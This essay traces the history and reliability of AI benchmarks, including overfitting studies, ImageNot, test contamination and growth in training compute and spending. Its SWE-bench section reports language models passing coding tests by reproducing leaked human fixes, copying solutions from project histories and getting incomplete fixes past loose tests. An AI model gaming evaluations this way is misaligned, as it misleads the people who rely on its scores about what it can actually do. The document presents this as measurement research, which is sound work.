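Code sharing was an old ambition. In 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set out to distribute his group's results on a CD-ROM from which anyone could reproduce them. He recalled that some people thought the group were "braggarts, liars, or crazy". Donoho explains that reproducing results was hard because a rerun needs the same data, the same versions of every supporting program and every undocumented choice the first team made. In the 2010s, cloud computing and software that packages a whole computing environment removed much of this difficulty.

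Free deep learning software also spared researchers from writing their own GPU code, as Krizhevsky had done for AlexNet and few others in computer vision could have. Caffe, which Yangqing Jia began as a graduate student at Berkeley and released in 2013, let people describe a network in a text file and train it on a GPU, or download networks that others had already trained. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch in early 2017. All three calculate gradients automatically, so a researcher could change a network's design in an afternoon, when deriving and programming the new gradients by hand might have taken weeks.

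Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, sped up the exchange of results between research groups. Suppose a group needs one month to improve on the latest result, and review and publication take another five. Successive improvements then come twice a year if groups wait for publication and twelve times a year if they read preprints. Real research is less orderly, but the effect is in the same direction. Koch and Peterson report that by 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, expected authors to cite relevant preprints posted at least three months before its deadline.

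A small benchmark could shorten the cycle further. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how model builders often tried a new design on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 first, and moved to ImageNet only if it looked promising. More than 15,000 papers reported scores on CIFAR-10, not counting the unpublished trials behind each one.

Koch and Peterson argue that companies benefited from publishing papers and releasing code, which kept academics working on questions that interested the companies and kept universities training their future staff. The companies also gave up little. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that in those years the value lay in the large private data sets, since the models themselves rarely changed. The companies never promised to go on sharing, and OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code after GPT-3 in 2020. Still,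 for most of the decade a company's advance reached its rivals and the universities within weeks. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook), told a US Senate committee in 2023 that shared code and data had been crucial to recent progress. He was in a good position to know, though not a neutral witness, since Meta had supported PyTorch for years.

### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks made AI research fast, but argue that they also made it narrow. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They draw on 45 long interviews with researchers, company managers and officials, including people at DARPA and NIST who had introduced the contests. They also use archives such as the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. In addition, they searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading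 AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. They then used a statistical method to estimate how often papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed.

Before 2012 no approach held the lead for long. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models, which reason with explicit probabilities, in the 2000s. Neural networks competed throughout. In 2013 the publication rate for deep learning rose sharply, while the rates for the other approaches stayed level. Koch and Peterson interpret the level rates as a decline, because the field as a whole was growing exponentially. If an approach stays at 500 papers while the field grows from 5,000 to 20,000, its share of the papers falls from a tenth to a fortieth.

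They explain this partly by career incentives. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to improve the current record holder slightly. Researchers also neglected other goals in favour of accuracy. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers could get credit for methods that learn from little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves. Large companies reinforced the pattern because they had the data and chips to build bigger networks and a commercial reason to prefer predictable gains. An Apple scientist told the interviewers that the easiest path was to "keep using the industry approach of adding more data and computation", and that an intellectual breakthrough would be much harder to predict.

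Some researchers in the field had the same worry. In a 2017 prize speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its users could make it work without understanding why. LeCun replied angrily that sticking to methods with good theory while ignoring others that work better is like looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Benchmark scores can't settle this dispute because it is about what research is for.

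In a related argument, Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli had proposed in a 2019 preprint that when a type of model becomes popular, people start to judge models in ways that make it more popular still. Once deep learning was popular, researchers ran more of their comparisons under the conditions that favour it. Dotan and Milli also argued that scoring by accuracy alone carries social values, because it favours organisations that can afford the data and chips and gives no weight to privacy or to the electricity used in training.

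Koch and Peterson wrote in an earlier version of their paper that benchmarking set the stage for deep learning. The abstract of the revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, similarly describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, while the opacity of those networks made it harder to judge research by any other means.

The revised account fits the dates better. Contests had organised speech research since 1987 and reached much of machine learning by the early 2000s, yet several approaches flourished side by side until 2012, so benchmarks alone evidently do not produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and say that theory, peer review and the shortage of computing power kept the earlier field diverse. Contests also overturned the favoured method at least twice, in 1988 and 2012, which weakens the claim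 that they reward caution. Perhaps they favour small steps in ordinary years but make it hard to ignore an outsider who wins by a wide margin.

The publication counts are also limited evidence that deep learning crowded out older methods. The number of papers on those methods did not fall, and the many newcomers to deep learning after 2012 might never have worked on Bayesian models, so it is unclear how much research the older approaches lost. The counts also come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, where researchers had good reason to mention deep learning after 2013, so they may overstate its growth.

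### Hardt's reply and the problem of cause

Hardt concedes all the usual charges against benchmarks, including that they narrow research, reward gaming and serve the interests of large companies. He argues that competition for places on the leaderboard has nevertheless been the main way that machine learning advances, and that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have "in some sense" worked. As evidence, he points out that a network that beats another on ImageNet usually beats it on other image collections too, even though the accuracy figures change from one collection to the next.

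This is a good answer to the charge that researchers were chasing meaningless numbers. That charge persists. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas, cites work in which the choice of test set determined which model looked best. It is a weaker answer to Koch and Peterson, who accept that the field progressed but say that it neglected other lines of research to do so. Stable rankings among neural networks are no evidence about methods that nobody developed. A reliable score also doesn't prove that competition for it caused the gains. Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

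Donoho disagrees with Koch and Peterson about those neglected methods. He suggests that another method might have improved just as impressively if it had won in 2012 and attracted the same money and talent. He points out that researchers have since developed designs that are easier to explain, take less compute to run, and could have matched AlexNet's gain. Koch and Peterson think that other families of models could not have made the same use of GPUs and large data sets. On present evidence they have the better case, because matching one year's result does not show that a method could have kept improving for a decade. But the resources went to deep learning, so other methods never had an equivalent trial.

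Interviews can't settle what would have happened otherwise. The officials who set up DARPA's contests know why they did it and what they saw afterwards, but they can't know whether speech research would have recovered its funding without the contests. Most of the leading figures of AI's first decades had died before Koch and Peterson began, and the people they could still interview tended to be those whose side had won. Publication trends can't isolate the effect of benchmarks either, because cheaper GPUs, larger data sets, free software and heavy corporate hiring all arrived within a few years of 2012, and any of them could have caused a jump in 2013.

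A rough comparison with contests outside AI suggests that shared tasks help a field find and spread a good method more than they help it create one. Since the 1990s, structural biologists have compared their predictions of protein shapes on a common task and score in a contest called CASP. Scores jumped only after machine learning researchers entered, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the task on its second attempt. In 2017, sociologists ran a similar contest, the Fragile Families challenge, which asked entrants to predict how families' lives would turn out. The data were too sparse for the machine learning methods of the day to make much use of them.

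## Tests of whether progress on benchmarks was real

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. But most papers of the period reported scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, whose labels were public, and thousands of researchers adjusted their networks to improve those scores. Such adjustments can raise scores without any gain in ability, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

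Suppose a network would label 75% of all possible photographs correctly, and a team trains 1,000 equally accurate variants of it. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, chance typically moves a score by about 0.4 points. If the variants' mistakes are unrelated, the luckiest one will score about 76.4%. The team publishes this as a gain of 1.4 points, other teams start from that variant, and the published record keeps rising even though the networks are no better. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) noted many complaints of this kind on the forums of Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests.

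### New photographs for old networks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for adaptive overfitting by running existing networks on new test sets, which they built by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two graduate students labelled them, as students had the first time. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs is known as ImageNetV2.

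Every network did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy for some of the ImageNet entries.

| Method | Original images | New images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
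| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |

The best network's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 96% on the old photographs to 90% on the new ones, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the contest. But the order of the networks hardly changed, and the gaps between them grew slightly. On ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A network with 60% on the old photographs would get about 46% on the new ones, and a network with 80% would get about 69%. A 20-point lead would therefore become a 22-point lead. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. Adaptive overfitting would have narrowed the gaps, because the newest networks had come out of the most rounds of tuning and should have lost the most.

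Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were harder. They had recorded how often Mechanical Turk workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, and used these rates to assemble three test sets from the same Flickr pool, all with correct labels. On the photographs that workers picked most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. It was 3.2 points lower on a set with a looser cut-off, and 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original's picking rates. The gap of about 14 points between the first and last of these sets is about as large as the whole range among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet.

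In a simple model, harder images can lower every score without changing the networks' ranking. Each network has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If every image has difficulty 0, networks with skills 1 and 2 score 84% and 98%. At difficulty 0.5, they score 69% and 93%, so the weaker network loses more. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but the results follow the same pattern.

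Their experiment could not rule out one kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated every network's score by about the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and the later networks would still have looked better. Because they had to collect new images, they could not tell how much of the drop in scores came from this inflation and how much from harder images.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

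Kaggle's contests can separate overfitting from differences in test difficulty. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for both without knowing which examples belong to which. They see only their public score until the deadline, and the private score decides the final ranking. A random split makes the parts equally hard, so a persistent gap between the two scores points to overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019).

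In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly between −2 and +2 points and centred on zero, so a uniform penalty seems unlikely. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them had not been split at random, and the other four had very small test sets, including one built from recordings of only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, in the four largest contests, the biggest of which drew more than 35,000 submissions. Two contests showed no clear gap. The other two had gaps of about one point, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

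The result surprised people who had spent years warning about test-set reuse, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) records its authors' surprise too. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more cautious and plots contests in which public and private scores differed widely. Because those plots include the contests with the largest average gaps on the site, they show that overfitting can happen but not that it is common. Kaggle contests also usually last only months, while researchers tuned on ImageNet for years. The ImageNetV2 result addresses the long period of tuning and the Kaggle result addresses the uniform penalty. Together, they make it unlikely that image scores were mainly an artefact of tuning.

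Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why the damage was so small. One is that researchers may unintentionally follow a rule Blum and Hardt proposed for contests, which updates the leaderboard only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The other is that networks trained in similar ways on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The 1,000 variants in the example above would then get nearly the same score, so a team that picked the best one would gain little from luck. The study's results don't favour either explanation.

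### Camera traps, eye scans and cassava leaves

ImageNetV2 and the original set pose the same task, so good scores on both might not carry over to other recognition tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each one further on six practical tasks, tuning every network extensively for every task. The table shows how many points, out of 100, the score on each task rose for every 10 extra points of ImageNet accuracy among networks with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy.

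| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, designs newer than VGG, a 2014 network, brought little or no gain. The satellite task had almost no room for improvement, because most networks already exceeded 99%. The eye task did have room, since the winner of the Kaggle contest that supplied its images scored 0.936 on the contest's measure, using 88,702 extra images and several networks combined. When Fang and colleagues trained their own networks with extra data and more varied images, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. Varying the colours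 and geometry of the training images by itself raised the score by about 0.03, more than any change of architecture did.

Fang's co-author Simon Kornblith had found in an earlier study that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on 12 other image sets very well. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 sets, like ImageNet, came from the web. They ruled out the number of categories and the number of training images as explanations for the two studies' different results, and concluded that ImageNet scores predict accuracy well on other web photographs but poorly on many images that specialists collect for a purpose.

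This finding casts more doubt on progress after 2014 than on earlier progress. AlexNet and other weak networks did worse than later ones on most of the six tasks, so early ImageNet gains did carry over. Scale also helped where newer designs had not. A large network that OpenAI had pre-trained on a much wider range of web images beat all 19 networks on four of the six tasks.

### ImageNot

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested whether the networks of the ImageNet era suited ImageNet's particular photographs, so that another data set would have led researchers to other designs. Salaudeen and Hardt built a data set that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 examples of each, but differs from it in nearly everything else they could change.

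Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot from a public collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. They listed the nouns in the captions that also appear in WordNet and removed every noun that ImageNet used. For each remaining category, a language model that had never been trained on ImageNet compared the captions with the dictionary definition, and they kept the images whose captions matched best. Nobody checked the labels by hand. ImageNet has many closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, while ImageNot's are arbitrary and include "cleats" and "batter". A network trained to tell which of the two sets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

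Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and a version of the Transformer for images. They knew how the designs rank on ImageNet, so they could have kept adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs in advance, gave every design the same budget, and widened the search only if a network failed to train at all.

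The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was much lower on ImageNot because many of its labels are wrong, but their proportional improvements over AlexNet matched those on ImageNet almost one for one, with a correlation of 0.99. The best network scored about 85% on ImageNet against AlexNet's 57%, or 1.49 times as much. On ImageNot it scored about 60% against AlexNet's 40%, or 1.5 times as much.

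Salaudeen and Hardt infer that, for comparing models, there may be "nothing all that special about ImageNet other than its scale and diversity". Their experiment is good evidence that ImageNet's choice of categories and its careful labels, which took 49,000 people to produce, were not needed to pick out the better designs. The careful labels did help in another way, since networks pre-trained on ImageNet adapted better to CIFAR-10 than networks pre-trained on ImageNot. The experiment can't show that scale matters, because ImageNot is as large as ImageNet. That claim depends on other evidence, such as Kornblith's finding that rankings carried over less cleanly to small, older datasets like Caltech 101.

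The inference also ignores how the nine designs were selected. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential designs, which had become influential because they did well on ImageNet. Designs that were tried on ImageNet and dropped are missing, and some of them might have won on ImageNot. So the experiment shows that a field using ImageNot would have recognised these nine as advances, in this order, but not that it would have invented them. It also can't show that researchers would have widely adopted a data set on which even the best network is wrong 40% of the time. The experiment doesn't conflict with the results on practical tasks, since ImageNot's pictures also came from the web.

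### Leaked answers

Language models can overfit a benchmark much more directly than image networks. Developers of image networks kept the test photographs out of training, but a language model trains on a large part of the web, where people post benchmark questions along with the answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of such a leak on one small model. After further training on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks. After training on slightly fewer examples that included three copies of all six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times as many, brought it to 61.2%. Leaking a few thousand examples therefore raised the average more than half as much as adding over a million clean ones.

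Leaked test questions don't necessarily change which model ranks first. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original wording of four benchmarks and on paraphrases. A model should do worse on a paraphrase if it has memorised the original question rather than being able to solve it. They first tried the method on 74 models that other researchers had trained further under known conditions, most of them on leaked test questions. Training on the original questions produced a gap of 18.7 points between the two wordings, while training only on the benchmark's legitimate training data produced none. The 47 public models ranked almost identically on the paraphrases and the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places. In a separate check on one mathematics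 benchmark, two of the deliberately contaminated models dropped 10 and 17 places.

This is more reassuring about comparisons between models of the same generation than about progress over time. Xiao and Cheng measured each model's gap relative to a Llama 2 model from 2023, so any leakage that all the models shared would cancel out. A chart of progress over time depends on the scores themselves, and a benchmark's answers have had more time to leak into the training data of newer models. The 47 models also come from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, before developers began training models heavily with reinforcement learning.

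### Coding tests that wore out

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding benchmark after OpenAI released it in August 2024. For each of its 500 problems, which come from real open-source projects, the model receives a bug report and the project's code and writes a fix. The fix must pass hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

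OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the bug report didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. If a model could not legitimately pass any of the faulty problems, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%.

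Some of the answers had also leaked. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the bug report for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on later release notes for the software it was repairing. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it, but did not estimate how many points the leaks had added.

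OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but soon withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken. A model that solved only the sound problems would score about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

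Some of the gain on these tests was nevertheless real. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR corrected for their strictness. After the correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the benchmark's. The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones also scored better with the maintainers. Their improvement was perhaps about 10 points a year slower than on the benchmark, but this difference shrank to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counted only models that had held the record.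 The study therefore gives good evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models were, but only weak evidence that it overstated how fast they were improving. METR also points out that the models had one attempt each, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review.

### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, so there is no fixed list of questions that could leak. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that companies could still overfit to the site.

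Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. As in the example of the 1,000 variants, the best of many noisy scores is too high on average, even if every version is equally good. Companies that had more models on the site, and whose models were shown more often, also collected more of the visitors' prompts. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from none to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set drawn from the site.

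Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, as they acknowledge. Their finding about private testing doesn't depend on their good faith, since they counted the versions. But their estimate of how much companies gained from the data extrapolates from one experiment, and they don't know how much of that data each company used in training.

### Which gains count as ability

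The evidence that progress was real is strongest for image recognition up to about 2018. Later networks beat earlier ones on fresh photographs and on a data set with different categories, so their ranking is reliable, but their exact error rates are not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recommends drawing conclusions from ImageNet rankings instead of error rates, and notes that about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs could reasonably carry more than one label. When researchers re-scored networks against several acceptable labels per photograph, the differences between the networks shrank. An error rate of 4% that becomes 10% on similar photographs is good evidence that a network recognizes images better than AlexNet did, but poor evidence that it does so as well as a person.

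For language models, a higher score is good evidence of ability if the model could not have seen the answers and its developer could not choose which result to publish. Writing new questions helps, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark built on recently published text, cautions that new pages can repeat old material the model may have seen. Expert review of finished work, as in METR's study, catches faults that automatic tests miss. Proofs of open problems are the most reliable test, because no answer exists to leak and a computer can check every step.

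Gains of a few points are least reliable on old public benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum. Unreliable gains distort estimates of what caused progress as well as how fast it happened. If a newer model outscores an older one trained with the same compute partly because the test answers were in its training data, researchers comparing the two will overestimate how much methods improved.

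## Records of growth in computing power, hardware and data

Growth in resources is easier to chart than growth in ability because test questions leak and become less useful over time, problems that do not affect counts of chips and training hours. Companies seldom publish those counts, though, so researchers usually have to estimate them.

### AlexNet's training compute, calculated twice

Krizhevsky and colleagues published enough about AlexNet to estimate its training compute by both of the usual methods, counting operations and multiplying chips by time. AlexNet uses about 724 million multiplications and as many additions to process one image, or 1.45 billion operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as this forward pass, so training on one image takes about 4.3 billion. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, or 108 million images in all. The total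 is about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, matching the figure in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

The other method starts from the two graphics cards, which could each do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second and ran for five to six days. At full speed they would have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in five and a half days, so they must have averaged about 31% of their top speed. Epoch AI's usual assumption of 10% would have given a total about three times too low.

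Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated growth rate because the growth has been so large. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly a billion times AlexNet's total, or growth of 5.1 times a year for almost 13 years. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of three, the yearly growth would still be between about 4.7 and 5.5 times. The choice of systems to include has been a far bigger problem for these estimates.

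### Why the first estimate was too fast

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period.

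The 3.4-month doubling did not last. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020. By the estimates of the time, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI estimated the growth in training compute again, using 123 systems dating back to 1952 that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their day. They found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards.

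| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 19 systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 72 ordinary-sized systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 16 unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
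| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The two studies give similar growth rates for the years they share. Sevilla's larger data set gives a doubling time of 3.7 months over nearly the same period as OpenAI's sample. Sevilla's group thinks that large companies began a separate line of very big models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and that OpenAI fitted a single steep trend to small early systems and a few much larger later ones. The group chose which models to call large partly by intuition and is not confident in the distinction.

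The 2018 result also depended heavily on its last data point. A 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet would put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's more recent list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. The lower figure may leave out the compute used to simulate the games the program trained on, which was most of the total. With that figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. In the same list, though, compute doubled every 3.3 months between AlexNet and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in early 2016, so the rapid early growth was probably real. Amodei and Hernandez were wrong mainly in treating it as a steady trend.

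Epoch AI's 2024 update found that growth in training compute among the ten largest models at each date slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year. One tentative explanation is a "compute overhang", meaning that until then researchers were running experiments much smaller than the available chips allowed, so they could scale up quickly with existing hardware. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. If this is right, part of the early growth came from a change in what researchers thought worth trying and had little to do with advances in chips.

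Fast growth also seems to have begun slightly before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Sevilla's group found no jump that year, and its results hardly change if the new era begins in 2010. In the same year as AlexNet, the Google network that learned to recognise cats used more computation, about 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The records include only 19 systems from before 2010, so nobody can date the start of fast growth precisely.

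### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute can grow because chips get faster, because developers use more of them, or because they run them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from logarithms: about 27% from faster chips, 41% from more chips and 33% from longer runs. The chips may also have spent more of their time at full speed, but figures for this exist for only 22 models, and the effect looks small.

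About three-quarters of the growth in training compute came from using more hardware for longer. Faster chips may also cost more, so it is more informative to compare spending with performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that computing performance per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. After three years, a developer with a fixed budget could have bought about 3.3 times as much compute, whereas training compute rises 125-fold over three years at the recorded rate of 5 times a year.

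Estimates of how fast training costs have risen vary. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. This counts energy, staff and the price of the chips spread over their useful life. Depending on which cost figure is used, higher spending explains between about 55% and 80% of the growth in compute, and more compute per dollar explains the rest.

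Chips have also improved unevenly. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Longer training runs will probably contribute less to compute growth from now on. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027.

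### Who is paying, and what money cannot yet buy

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at the pace OpenAI had reported would quickly become unaffordable. Growth did slow, but companies have since accepted budgets that would have seemed absurd in 2018. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, according to work by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh summarised in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $801 billion. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

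The plans grew during 2026 itself. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what the four largest spenders expected in January and in October.

| Company | Expected 2026 spending, January | Expected 2026 spending, October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
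| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Of these five companies, only Microsoft brought in more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on buildings and equipment. Capital spending by the five firms in van Nieuwerburgh's study was 38% of their operating cash in 2020 and will be 113% in 2026, so they now have to borrow or raise money to keep building.

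Supply problems are delaying some data centre spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that grid connection delays and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back new data centres. Planned projects in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Even so, the capacity of 93 large AI sites that the agency tracks by satellite grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. But new transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as a large data centre.

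Packaging joins processors and stacks of fast memory into one unit so that data can move between them quickly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does much of this work. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that its chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts TSMC's capacity at about 106,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The machines TSMC needs used to arrive in three to six months and now take up to eight. Newer chips also take longer to test, with Blackwell taking three to four times as long as the previous generation.

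So far, these shortages have affected the industry as a whole more than the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate of frontier training compute. The leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI expects this to continue for a while, because top developers still don't use most of the world's AI chips, but their share cannot grow indefinitely. Once it stops growing, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

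### How much more data the models read

Image training sets grew nearly 5,000-fold, from the 1.2 million hand-checked photographs in the 2012 ImageNet contest to public collections such as the 5.8 billion captioned web images from which Salaudeen and Hardt drew ImageNot. This growth depended on giving up Li's careful labelling and using whatever captions the web pages had.

The amount of text used to train a language model can be worked out from its training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so dividing the compute by six times the number of parameters gives the number of tokens the model processed. The results for four models in Epoch AI's list are below. Llama is Meta's family of language models.

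| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
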